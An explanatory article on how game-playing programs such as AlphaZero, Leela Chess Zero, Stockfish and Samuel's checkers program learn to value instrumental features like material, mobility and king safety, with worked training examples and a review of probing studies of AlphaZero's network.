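# Means and ends in the learned value functions of game-playing programs

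## What does a chess program value, and how does it choose a move?

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. The strongest engines now evaluate positions with a neural network, a large formula whose numerical settings are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Researchers have studied three of them closely. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaZero, whose code DeepMind did not release. Stockfish is an older open-source engine. Its developers wrote its rules for evaluating positions by hand until 2020, when they added a small, fast neural network called NNUE.

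A chess game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss. Yet the networks in these engines respond to features such as how many pieces each side has left, which matter only because they help a player win. This raises the question of whether a program with such a network treats the means as an end and pursues pieces for their own sake. Answering it requires distinguishing the goal of the game, the program's estimate of how the game is going, and the procedure that turns estimates into moves.

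An engine needs estimates because it cannot calculate to the end of the game. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) divides an engine's work into search, which is trying out moves and replies, and evaluation, which is judging a position as it stands. Its example is the "Greek gift", a well-known sacrifice in which White gives up a bishop for a pawn beside the black king. Before any search, the position looks only slightly better for White because the two sides have equal material. After searching a few moves, the engine finds that White either forces checkmate or wins material, and it revises its evaluation of the starting position. In most positions, though, no line of reasonable length leads to such a clear result, so the engine has to stop searching and evaluate an unfinished game.

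### Reward, policy and value

The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The *reward* is the signal that defines success. In chess it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it arrives only when the game ends. A *policy* is a way of playing: a rule that gives, for every position, the probability of each legal move. A *value function* estimates, for each position, the reward still to come. If z stands for the final result, the value of a position s under a policy π is

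V(s) = E[z | s, π],

the average result over many games that start from s and continue according to π. Since a win counts +1 and a loss −1, this equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A position that White wins 40% of the time, draws 50% and loses 10% has a value of 0.30 for White. So does one that White wins 30% of the time and never loses.

The definition of value includes the policy because the same position can be worth different amounts to different players. A king, bishop and knight can nearly always force checkmate against a lone king, but the technique is hard. The position's value is close to +1 for an expert, but 0.5 for a beginner who succeeds half the time and otherwise draws. If both sides played perfectly, every position would be worth exactly +1, 0 or −1, and a player who knew these values could choose a move by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows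 them for chess as a whole. The fractions that engines use express uncertainty about how imperfect play will turn out.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to use the reward to specify what a program should achieve, not how it should do so. A chess program, for example, should receive reward only for winning, and not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If the designer rewarded captures, the program might find a way to make them "even at the cost of losing the game".

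The textbook's account of values complicates the warning. Values are predictions of reward, and the only purpose of estimating them is to obtain more reward. But a program chooses its moves by their values, because the reward is usually many moves away. The textbook recommends the initial value function as a good place for a designer's prior knowledge about how to succeed. Knowledge that a queen is worth having therefore belongs not in the reward but in the value function, which guides the choice of moves.

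### Material, mobility and king safety

Most of that knowledge is about *features*, which are properties of a position that a person or a program can measure. Three features recur throughout the study of chess engines.

*Material* is the balance of pieces, weighted by type. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's 2018 announcement of its full results, describes the modern game as resting on the idea that each piece has a value and the side with the greater total has a material advantage. The customary values are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Extra pieces help because a player can attack a square with more pieces than the opponent can defend it with, and because an extra pawn may reach the far end of the board and become a queen. A material advantage doesn't guarantee a win. For example, a king and bishop against a lone king is a three-point advantage but a draw,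 because a single bishop cannot deliver checkmate.

*Mobility* is the number of useful squares to which a side's pieces can move. A knight in the middle of the board can reach eight squares and a knight in the corner only two, so the central knight can join an attack or a defence much sooner. *King safety* is how well a king is sheltered from attack, usually by a row of its own pawns. It matters because checkmate, an attack on the king that no legal move can answer, ends the game whatever else is on the board. The sheltering pawns can also trap the king. Many games end when an enemy rook reaches the king's back row and three unmoved pawns block the king's escape.

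All three are *instrumental features*: they earn no reward themselves, but they predict a win or help to bring one about. Older engines added them up explicitly. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the Stockfish of that time as computing a list of features φ(s), among them material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and multiplying each by a weight:

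v(s, w) = φ₁(s)w₁ + φ₂(s)w₂ + …

Chess programmers call a program's score for a position the *evaluation* and traditionally measure it in *centipawns*, hundredths of a pawn. Suppose White is a pawn ahead (+100), can move its pieces to four more squares than Black can, at 5 centipawns each (+20), and has an exposed king (−50). The evaluation is +70.

According to *General terms*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, that handwritten sum was slightly faster than NNUE but much less accurate, and Stockfish now generally relies on the network. Nobody writes a queen's value into a network of this kind, so any effect material has on its evaluation comes from weights set in training. Stockfish's FAQ says the new evaluation is "much less tied to material value", so the developers rescaled it to make 1.0 mean a 50% chance of winning instead of an extra pawn.

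### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives two outputs. The *value head* returns the expected result as a number between −1 and +1. The *policy head* returns a probability for each move, as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. Lc0 has the same design, except that its value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In the simplest version, the program subtracts the probability of a loss from the probability of a win to get a single number.

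Both engines use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root and legal moves as branches. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the loop that the program repeats. Starting at the root, the program follows one move after another until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, called a *leaf*. The network assigns the leaf a number. The program then carries that number back up the path and updates the average for every position along the way, reversing the sign at each step because what is good for White is bad for Black. Then it starts again from the root.

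On the way down, the program always takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the leaves that earlier visits found beyond that move. U is a bonus for exploration:

U = c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N)

Here P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the move, N(parent) is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. The bonus is large for moves that look plausible and have few visits, and it shrinks with each visit.

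For example, in a position with 100 visits and c = 1.5, move A might have an average of 0.30, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits, which gives it a bonus of 0.12 and a total of 0.42. Move B has an average of 0.20, a probability of 0.1 and 5 visits, which gives it a bonus of 0.25 and a total of 0.45, so the search visits B next. If the new leaf is also worth 0.20, B's total drops just below A's and the search returns to A.

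When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, which might rest on a few leaf positions that happened to score well. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the AlphaZero work, shows one such search from a game against Stockfish, with snapshots from 100 simulations up to a million. AlphaZero considers advancing one pawn but finally advances another. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

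### How Stockfish searches

Stockfish uses an older method, minimax search, which assumes that both players choose well. Working back from the leaves to the root, the program takes the branch with the highest score at White's turns and the branch with the lowest at Black's. The score of a move is therefore the score of the leaf reached by best play from both sides. Stockfish uses a faster form of minimax, *alpha-beta* search, which skips branches that cannot affect the answer. If White already has a move that secures +8 and the first reply to another move brings White down to −5, the program can skip the remaining replies to that other move. Stockfish also looks less deeply at moves that seem unpromising. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, point out that a reported depth of 30 half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one player) therefore does not mean that the engine has examined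 every line to that depth.

A search that stopped at a fixed depth would produce badly wrong scores if it stopped in the middle of an exchange. Suppose the last move in a line is a queen capturing a pawn that another pawn defends. Counting material at that point gives a gain of one point, but once the other pawn recaptures, the net result is a loss of eight. Stockfish therefore adds a *quiescence search* at the end of each line, which plays out captures and similar forcing moves until the position is quiet, and only then applies the evaluation.

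AlphaZero averages its value function's estimates over many leaves, where Stockfish relies on the estimate at one. In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets a network's errors partly cancel, while minimax carries the biggest errors up to the root. They give this as a reason why their slower search could compete.

### Finished games and unfinished ones

Neither program applies its value function when a line of search reaches checkmate or a draw under the rules, because the result is then known. AlphaZero uses the rules to score such positions with the true result, and Lc0 likewise assigns the value without using its network. Conventional engines also detect the end of the game during the search. In *How does an engine determine mate and stalemate*, the chess programmer H. G. Muller recommends a routine that returns the maximum score, without counting pieces, as soon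 as a line of moves captures the enemy king.

Stockfish puts a forced mate at the top of its scale, which runs to 32,000 in the program's internal units. According to a developer's note reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20170917-0844* (2017), the score falls by one for each half-move before the mate, so a quicker mate ranks above a slower one. In AlphaZero's reward, a win is worth +1 however long it takes. Stockfish scores a draw as zero, give or take one internal unit, which it adds at random to avoid overlooking repetitions.

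The engine can also look up the result of endings with very few pieces, for which programmers have computed complete tables of the outcome under perfect play. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported a won position from these tables as 200 pawns, minus a hundredth of a pawn for each half-move needed to reach that position. The value function scores every other leaf.

A small tree with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of score interact. White can capture Black's queen (move A) or give check with a rook that Black can take (move B). Black has two replies to each move, and White can checkmate after either reply to B. The last two columns give White's score on AlphaZero's scale and on a Stockfish-like scale where a queen is worth 900 and checkmate 32,000.

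| Line | Position at the end | Scored by | Expected result | Engine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | White is a queen ahead | value function | +0.94 | +900 |
| A, second reply | White is a queen ahead, less a pawn | value function | +0.90 | +800 |
| B, Black takes the rook, mate | game over | rules | +1 | +31,997 |
| B, Black's king steps aside, mate | game over | rules | +1 | +31,997 |

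With alpha-beta search, Black answers A with the second reply, so A is worth +800. Both replies to B lose to mate on the third half-move, so B is worth 31,997, far more than winning a queen, and White gives up the rook. A search that stopped one half-move sooner would miss the mate and count only the lost rook, so it would score B at about −500 and play A.

AlphaZero's search reaches the same choice more gradually. Suppose the first three visits to B end before the mate, and the network values those leaves at −0.60 on average because of the lost rook. Every later visit reaches the mate and returns +1. After k visits the average for B is (k − 4.8)/k, which passes A's 0.90 only at the forty-ninth visit. The exact scores eventually outweigh the early estimates because no output of the value head can exceed +1, the score of a real win. The result depends heavily on whether the policy head and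 the exploration bonus send enough visits to B.

In a real game, checkmate may be many more moves away. Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish 14 and Lc0 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed endgame that several grandmasters failed to solve at a tournament in 1987. In the corrected version, White is behind in material but can force checkmate in 30 half-moves with a line that includes a sacrifice. Stockfish took about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor to find it. It then scored the first move of that line as a certain win and every other first move as about three pawns or more in Black's favour. Maharaj and colleagues think Stockfish was probably slow because it placed the sacrifice near the end of its list of moves to try, since the alternatives left White with more material.

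Lc0 searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. It spent 92.5% of them on a different first move and gave the winning one a 4.9% chance of success. Once the researchers played the winning first move for it, Lc0 found the mate after 5.5 million positions, where Stockfish needed around 500 million.

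## How does training put material, mobility and king safety into the evaluation?

AlphaZero's network started with random weights, and the program then played 44 million games of chess against itself, according to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues. Training repeatedly changed the weights slightly to bring the network's estimates closer to the results of those games.

For each position, training compares v, the value head's output, with z, the final result for the player whose turn it was. The error is (z − v)², and each change to the weights makes it a little smaller. The full formula has two more terms, which train the policy head to match the search's choice of moves and keep the weights small. Every position in which the eventual winner was to move gets a z of +1, whether it comes from the opening or from the move before checkmate. The data doesn't mark which moves or features decided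 the game.

The average result is the single number that gives the smallest total squared error over many games. If ten games pass through the same position and the player to move wins seven and loses three, the best v is 0.4, which is an estimate of E[z | s, π]. Most chess positions occur only once, however, so the network can't learn a separate average for each. It has to give similar positions similar numbers, and features such as material let it combine evidence from thousands of different positions.

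### One update, worked through

A model with a single weight shows how this happens. Let f be White's lead in material, measured in pawns, and let the estimate be

v = tanh(w · f).

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, and AlphaZero's value head also ends with it. With a loss of ½(z − v)² and a step size of 0.01, calculus gives this rule for changing the weight after a game:

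w ← w + 0.01 · (z − v) · (1 − v²) · f

The factor (z − v) is the error, (1 − v²) is the slope of tanh, and f is the feature's value in the position. Suppose w starts at 0, so the model scores every position as even. White is a knight up (f = 3) and goes on to win (z = 1). The weight rises by 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 3, to 0.03, and the position's estimate rises from 0 to tanh(0.09), about 0.09. The estimate also changes for every other position with unequal material. A position where White is one pawn ahead now scores 0.03, although no such position has appeared in training.

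If White loses the next game from a similar position, the weight drops by about 0.032, to slightly below zero. So the weight grows only if the side with more material wins more often than it loses, and it stops growing, on average, when the estimate matches the average result. The table shows where w settles for three imaginary players who each play many games a knight ahead against an equal opponent.

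| Results when a knight ahead | Average result | Final weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Near-random moves: wins 8%, draws 87%, loses 5% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Average player: wins 60%, draws 20%, loses 20% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Strong player: wins 85%, draws 10%, loses 5% | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The knight is the same in all three rows, but its weight differs because the players differ in how well they can turn an extra knight into checkmate. Near-random players seldom manage it. During self-play, as the program gets better at winning with extra pieces, those pieces predict wins more reliably, so their weight rises and the search favours moves that gain more of them. King safety likewise matters little until the opponent has learned to attack an exposed king.

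The results also determine the weight's sign. In give-away chess, where a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, the side that is a knight up would tend to lose, and the same rule would move w from 0 to −0.03 after the first such loss.

### Features that predict a win without causing it

The update rule doesn't take causes into account. Suppose the model has a second input, g, which measures the captured pieces beside the board in the same units as f. A player who is a knight up on the board is always a knight up in captured pieces too, so g = f. After the first won game, both weights rise to 0.03. For the strong player in the table, both end at about 0.18, half of 0.37. The captured pieces can't affect the game, but they get as much weight as the pieces on the board.

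The duplication does no harm while the two measures agree, and only games in which they disagree could separate their effects. If someone sometimes hid part of the pile, the results would still depend on the pieces on the board, and over many games the weight would shift from g to f. A feature that merely accompanies winning therefore keeps its weight when the training games never separate it from the real cause or when the model cannot represent that cause. Real chess features often both contribute to winning and accompany it for other reasons. A rook that reaches the opponent's second row attacks pawns and confines the king, which helps to win. But a player who gets a rook there has often outplayed the opponent already, so some of the weight given to the rook's position will reflect that earlier play.

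Self-play partly protects against overweighting a feature that only accompanies wins, because the program picks its moves with the weights it is learning. If it started to favor such a feature, it would reach many positions that had the feature but no real advantage. It would fail to win many of those games, and the updates would lower the weight. A network trained on a fixed collection of other players' games doesn't get this correction.

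### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program he developed at IBM in the 1950s. It scored positions with a weighted sum, much as Stockfish later did. The program chose 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 and set their signs and weights itself, but Samuel computed the piece advantage separately and did not let the program change its weight.

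The exception was necessary because the program learned from its own later scores. After each move, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score from a search of the new position, and treated the difference as an error in the earlier score. It gave more weight to terms that tended to be positive when the score later rose, and reversed the signs of terms that tended to predict the wrong direction of change. But a score that only has to predict later scores can lose all connection with the game, since a program that scored every position as zero would never find an error.

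The fixed piece term connected the program's learning to winning. Samuel warned that reversing the term's sign would make the program play give-away checkers, and that learning would then only make it better at giving pieces away. He called the term "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". Samuel had to choose the sign himself, whereas in the worked example above the results of games determine it.

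During learning, piece advantage largely served as a proxy for winning. A term such as mobility gained weight because it correlated with later rises in a score that piece advantage dominated, and the program doubled its adjustments when the number of pieces had changed. Samuel described the terms with small weights as intermediate goals on the way to the larger ones. A better position should lead to extra pieces, and extra pieces to a win. He wrote that if the program could look far enough ahead, it would only need to check whether it was still in the game. The weighted sum did not include the end of the game, when one side cannot move, and the program tested for that separately.

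Game results also influenced training, but more crudely. The learning version of the program, Alpha, played against a version with frozen weights, Beta. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. After three failures, the program usually set Alpha's leading weight to zero, which was meant to get Alpha out of a dead end.

Samuel came to think poorly of this way of assigning credit. In a draft epilogue from a file dated 1980, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that in any one instance the program had to credit or debit all its parameters more or less indiscriminately, and could rely only on the average over many instances to distinguish between them. He thought the program improved at all only because of its brute speed. AlphaZero's training has the same limitation but is vastly faster.

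### Learning from wins and losses

Later programs used *temporal-difference learning*, which moves the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one, and the last estimate towards the true result of the game. If a position scores 0.2 and the next scores 0.5, the first estimate goes up. As in Samuel's program, a feature can gain weight by predicting another feature that already has some. Mobility, for example, may gain weight because it leads to extra pieces. Unlike in Samuel's program, pieces keep their weight only if they lead to wins, because the last estimate is trained to match a real win or loss.

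The chapter *Applications and Case Studies* in Sutton and Barto's textbook describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s. The program received a reward only for winning. The first version started with random weights, and its early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won almost by accident. After 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as the best earlier programs, including Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' moves and used features designed for backgammon.

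Don Beal and Martin Smith tried the same idea on chess in 1997, with an evaluation that counted only material. The program played itself, with some random moves for variety, and adjusted the value of each type of piece. After about 2,000 games, its values were at least as good as the standard ones. The method also worked for shogi, which has no standard piece values for a programmer to copy.

KnightCap, a chess program by Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver, learned the weights of a much richer set of features while playing on a public internet server. Because minimax search takes its score from a leaf, the programmers adjusted the weights using the features of that leaf rather than those of the position on the board. KnightCap's rating rose from 1650 to 2100 in 308 games. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93% against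 them.

### What goes into Stockfish's network

Stockfish's learned evaluation uses NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which Yu Nasu introduced for shogi programs in 2018 and Hisayori Noda adapted to Stockfish. The network has to be fast because Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second.

Each input to the network is either 1 or 0 and stands for a combination of a king's square, a type of piece and that piece's square. One input, for example, is 1 when a player's king is on g1 and the same player's knight is on f3. Stockfish 14 has 45,056 inputs from each side's point of view, the product of 64 king squares, 11 types of piece and 64 squares for each type (Chessprogramming wiki, *Stockfish NNUE*, 2021). At most 32 of them are 1, one for each piece on the board. A typical move changes only a few, so the program updates the first layer by subtracting the old contributions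 and adding the new ones instead of recalculating the whole layer.

None of these inputs is material, mobility or king safety, but the design makes some of the three easier to learn than others. Material can be learned through a direct path to the output. In Stockfish 14, the first layer produces 520 numbers for each side, of which 512 go through further layers and eight go straight to the output. On the direct path, each combination of piece, square and king square has its own number, and the program adds up the numbers for the pieces on the board. This works like a hand-written table of piece values, except that training fills in the table. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the path was meant to help the network learn positions with unbalanced material.

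Pairing every piece with a king's square helps the network evaluate king safety. A pawn on g2 can have one value when its king is behind it on g1 and another when the king is still in the centre. Mobility is harder to evaluate, because the number of squares a bishop can reach depends on what else is on its diagonals. The later layers have to compute that from combinations of inputs. Stockfish 18 made part of this easier by adding "threat inputs", which encode more directly which pieces are under attack. *Stockfish TI is coming*, a forum thread that quotes the code change, describes these inputs as pairs of pieces on particular squares.

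The network also has eight sets of later layers, and the program chooses among them by the number of pieces on the board. With n pieces it uses set (n − 1)/4, rounded down, so it uses set 7 for the full 32 pieces and set 2 for ten. The eight numbers on the direct path let piece values vary with the number of pieces too, so a rook may be worth a different amount in a crowded middlegame than in an endgame.

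Stockfish's programmers wrote part of the evaluation by hand instead of leaving it all to the network. The 2021 version shrank the evaluation towards zero as the game approached a draw under the fifty-move rule, which allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. An extra rook therefore counted for less the longer the game went without either.

### What Stockfish's network learned from

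AlphaZero's value head learned only from results. The usual training for NNUE mixes results with the scores that a search has produced. A post on the chess programmers' forum TalkChess, *TL;DR*, gives the loss as the square of σ(output) − target, where the target is a blend that can be written as

target = λ · σ(search score) + (1 − λ) · result.

Here σ turns a search score into an expected result between 0 and 1, and the game's actual result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The target is a weighted average of the two, with weight λ on the expected result and 1 − λ on the actual one. Suppose a search scores a position at +300 because White is a knight up, σ turns this into 0.70, and the game ends in a draw. The target is 0.60 if λ = 0.5, and 0.70 if λ = 1, since the draw then has no effect.

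The search score reflects whatever the searching program's own evaluation contains. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* records that volunteers supplied the first networks when Stockfish adopted NNUE in August 2020. According to the release notes for Stockfish 12, which followed in September, training used the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Those early searches scored their leaf positions with the hand-written sum of material, mobility, king safety and other features.

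A network that imitates such searches can pick up these features by copying the hand-written terms or by learning to predict their later values. If a search finds that a trapped bishop will be lost four moves later, it gives the current position a low score even though material is still level. A network trained on many such scores will give lower scores to positions with a trapped piece, even if the hand-written evaluation has no term for trapped pieces. As in Samuel's program, the positional feature then gets its weight because it predicts material.

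A network trained on suitable positions can make an engine stronger than the hand-written function that scored them. In *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024) trained a small NNUE for Chinese chess on evaluations from a very simple hand-written function that only gave each piece a value for each square. They took positions from 44,000 games between masters and 30,000 between engines, and discarded any in which a capture or a short tactic would quickly change the score. The engine with the network won 65% of its games against the version with the hand-written function. It also stopped falling for an opening trap in which the opponent gives up four pawns for an attack.

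Tan and Watkinson Medina also warn against training only on positions where the two sides are about equal. They write that an engine trained that way would give away two rooks for nothing and still score the position as level, so they recommend that at least 40% of the positions have a clear imbalance. The rook example is an illustration without measurements, but it follows from the update rule. If f is 0 in every training position, w never changes, and the network never learns what material is worth.

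Stockfish's developers were also cautious at first about positions with unbalanced material. An earlier copy of the wiki's page, *Stockfish NNUE*, describes the engine of August 2020 as a hybrid that used the network only when material was fairly balanced and used the hand-written evaluation otherwise. The network roughly halved the speed of the search, but the new engine still tested at least 80 rating points stronger than the old one. The hand-written evaluation stayed in the program until version 16.1 in 2024.

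In June 2021 Stockfish began to use a network trained on data from Lc0, which the Leela project had published under an open licence, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021). Lc0 follows AlphaZero's method, so its estimates derive from game results rather than a programmer's list of features. For version 18, Stockfish's developers reported that they could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0. The current version is Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. Its network has new inputs for pairs of pawns and was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

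### Rediscovered or inherited

AlphaZero learned from game results what the first NNUE networks partly took from human rules. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to predict what a piece is worth in a given position, cites values that DeepMind derived from the effect of piece counts on AlphaZero's predicted results: 1 for a pawn, 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. The customary whole-number values, which go back to Italian players of the eighteenth century, also put a knight at three pawns, so a network that scores it at about three could have got the number from either source.

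The two training methods would produce different evaluations if the rules changed to those of give-away chess. An AlphaZero-style program retrained from scratch would come to score extra pieces as a disadvantage, because the side with more of them would keep losing. A network trained to imitate searches that use the old hand-written evaluation would still score extra pieces as an advantage, except where the searches reached the end of the game. Only the part of its training target that comes from game results would counteract this, and when λ = 1 the target doesn't include results.

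Stockfish's current network falls between these cases. Its training targets no longer come from hand-written rules, but they reflect how games go when Leela plays them, and the two engines can win different positions. In Plaskett's Puzzle, Leela missed the forced mate that Stockfish found. If a Leela network with the same weakness labelled that position for training, Stockfish's network would learn to score a winning position as poor, and Stockfish's search would have to correct the error.

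## What has been found inside AlphaZero's network?

If extra pieces help AlphaZero win its games against itself, training on the results should teach its network to score positions with extra pieces highly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined the network to see whether this had happened. The researchers, from DeepMind and Google, searched for features that human players use at many points in the network's training and measured how closely the value head's output followed them. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

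### Reading a feature with a probe

The network processes a position in 20 layers. Each layer turns its input into 16,384 numbers called *activations*, 256 for each square of the board. The value head and the policy head both use the last layer's activations. The activations have no labels such as "mobility", so finding a feature among them requires a second, much simpler model called a *probe*.

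For each feature, each layer and each saved version of the network, McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula

g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They chose the weights to minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|,

where c is the feature's true value in each position. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which makes the probe *sparse*: it uses only a small share of the activations. The network itself stays unchanged.

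The probe has to be simple because the position of the pieces already determines every feature. A powerful enough model could work out mobility from the board alone, and its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. A weighted sum of a few activations cannot do that calculation, so if it predicts mobility well, the network must have done most of the calculation already.

The true values came mainly from Stockfish 8, an older version with a handwritten evaluation that gives separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features, as well as a total. The king-safety score takes into account the enemy pieces aimed at the squares around the king and the pawns that shelter it. McGrath and colleagues added 116 features, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For yes-or-no features, the probe predicts a probability.

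They took positions from a large archive of human games, with 100,000 positions to train each probe on a numerical feature and another 30,000 to test it. The test score for these features is

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average).

A perfect probe has an r² of 1. If always guessing the average mobility gives a mean squared error of 100 and the probe's error is 25, the probe's r² is 0.75.

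Two controls help interpret the scores. A probe trained on the network's input, the plain encoding of the board, shows how much of a feature is easy to read before the network processes the board. A probe trained to predict random numbers tests whether the method finds patterns where there are none, and it scored about zero throughout. The researchers could also compare each result with the score from the untrained network, which had random weights.

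### Which features appear, when and where

McGrath and colleagues presented the scores in "what-when-where plots", one for each feature, with training step on one axis and layer on the other. Training lasted a million steps, and each step adjusted the network's weights using 4,096 positions.

Probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score at first, but their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other features became easier to read from around 32,000 steps. A second training run from different random weights produced similar plots. AlphaZero was trained without human games or Stockfish scores, yet its activations contained enough information to reconstruct most of Stockfish's evaluation of a position. However, a probe can extract information that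 the value head doesn't use, so the value head may still have evaluated positions differently from Stockfish.

Probes for material could read each player's piece count from the input and from every layer. The difference between the two counts became readable only with training, and was easier to read in deeper layers. A weighted sum of the inputs could calculate this difference, but it would have to include every type of piece on every square, which the penalty on the probe's weights discourages. McGrath and colleagues infer that the trained network stores the difference in a compact form.

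Stockfish's material score also includes adjustments for the position, and a separate *imbalance* score gives credit for combinations such as a pair of bishops. In well-trained networks, probes predict imbalance and threats best from an early layer and much less well from later ones. After 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers. Either the network uses this information and then discards it, or it converts it into a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. McGrath and colleagues think such features are probably intermediate calculations that don't feed directly into the choice of move or the value.

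Some features never became readable, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop. This may be a weakness of the method. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe for a pawn feature may need more activations than the penalty allows.

In all 12 of the most extreme cases where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation does not need to account for such captures because its quiescence search plays them out first. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its network has to account for some of what will happen next. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and were more accurate in later layers. Later research on Leela's network investigates look-ahead over more moves.

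Hammersborg and Strümke repeated the probing on large open-source chess models in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) and got similar results, so the findings do not depend on DeepMind's private network. For their earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), they trained small networks by self-play on boards of 4×5 and 6×6 squares. The 4×5 network first learned to represent a material advantage, then a threat to the opponent's queen, and later a threat of checkmate. On the 6×6 board, however, probes could detect material advantage and mate threats even before training, which shows why the comparison with an untrained network is necessary.

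### Predicting the value head from human features

The most direct evidence about what AlphaZero values comes from a different calculation. Instead of predicting features from activations, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from features, using

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b),

where c is now a list of feature values for the position. This is the same kind of formula as the single-weight model of material, v = tanh(w · f), but they fitted it to AlphaZero's estimates instead of to the results of games. They chose the weights that minimised the average absolute difference between v̂ and the value head's output over 100,000 positions, and repeated this for successive versions of the network.

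In the first version of the calculation, c contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing a piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. If a pawn has a weight of 0.12 and a rook 0.60, the rook is worth five pawns. Because of the tanh, a rook adds less when a player is already far ahead. With these invented weights and b = 0, one extra rook raises the estimate from 0 to 0.54, and a second raises it only to 0.83. AlphaZero's piece values settled close to the conventional ones after about 128,000 steps.

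The second version used six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats, and space, which counts safe squares near the centre on a player's own side of the board. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between positions, to make the weights comparable. Material gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Space had a comparatively low weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

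The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), repeated the calculation over three training runs and revised the timing, though material still came early and the subtler features later. The weights of material and space were already distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps. The weights of king safety, threats and mobility became distinguishable from zero only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 onward.

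Training on results could produce this order, since an exposed king does little harm until AlphaZero learns to attack it, while extra pieces help even weak players. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that when moves are almost random, the side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to give checkmate by chance, which makes material a simple and reliable proxy for winning. But material is also easier to compute than mobility, because the network needs several layers to trace a bishop's path across the board. The order of learning doesn't show which explanation matters more.

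The weights need careful interpretation because they describe an approximation to the value head, not its actual calculation. A side with extra pieces usually has more mobility too, so the fit has to divide the credit between the two features. The positions also come from human games, in which a player who is a pawn down has often given it up in exchange for another advantage. That could make a pawn look less valuable than it would in randomly chosen positions.

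Even so, the regression shows that a network trained only on results came to score positions much as if it had a table of piece values. An accurate forecast of wins and losses would also give material a large weight, so the regression doesn't show that material matters to AlphaZero for its own sake.

### Kramnik's assessment of the games

Kramnik approached the same question by looking at how AlphaZero played. The researchers had versions from four stages of one training run play each other in 100-game matches. Kramnik described how their play differed before he saw the study's other results.

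| Versions, by training steps | Wins and losses of the later version | Main difference according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 wins, no losses | The earlier version misjudges material in complex positions and loses it in bad exchanges. |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 1 loss | The earlier version underestimates attacks and long-term sacrifices against it and overestimates its own attacks. |
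| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 8 losses | The later version understands much better which attacks will succeed. |

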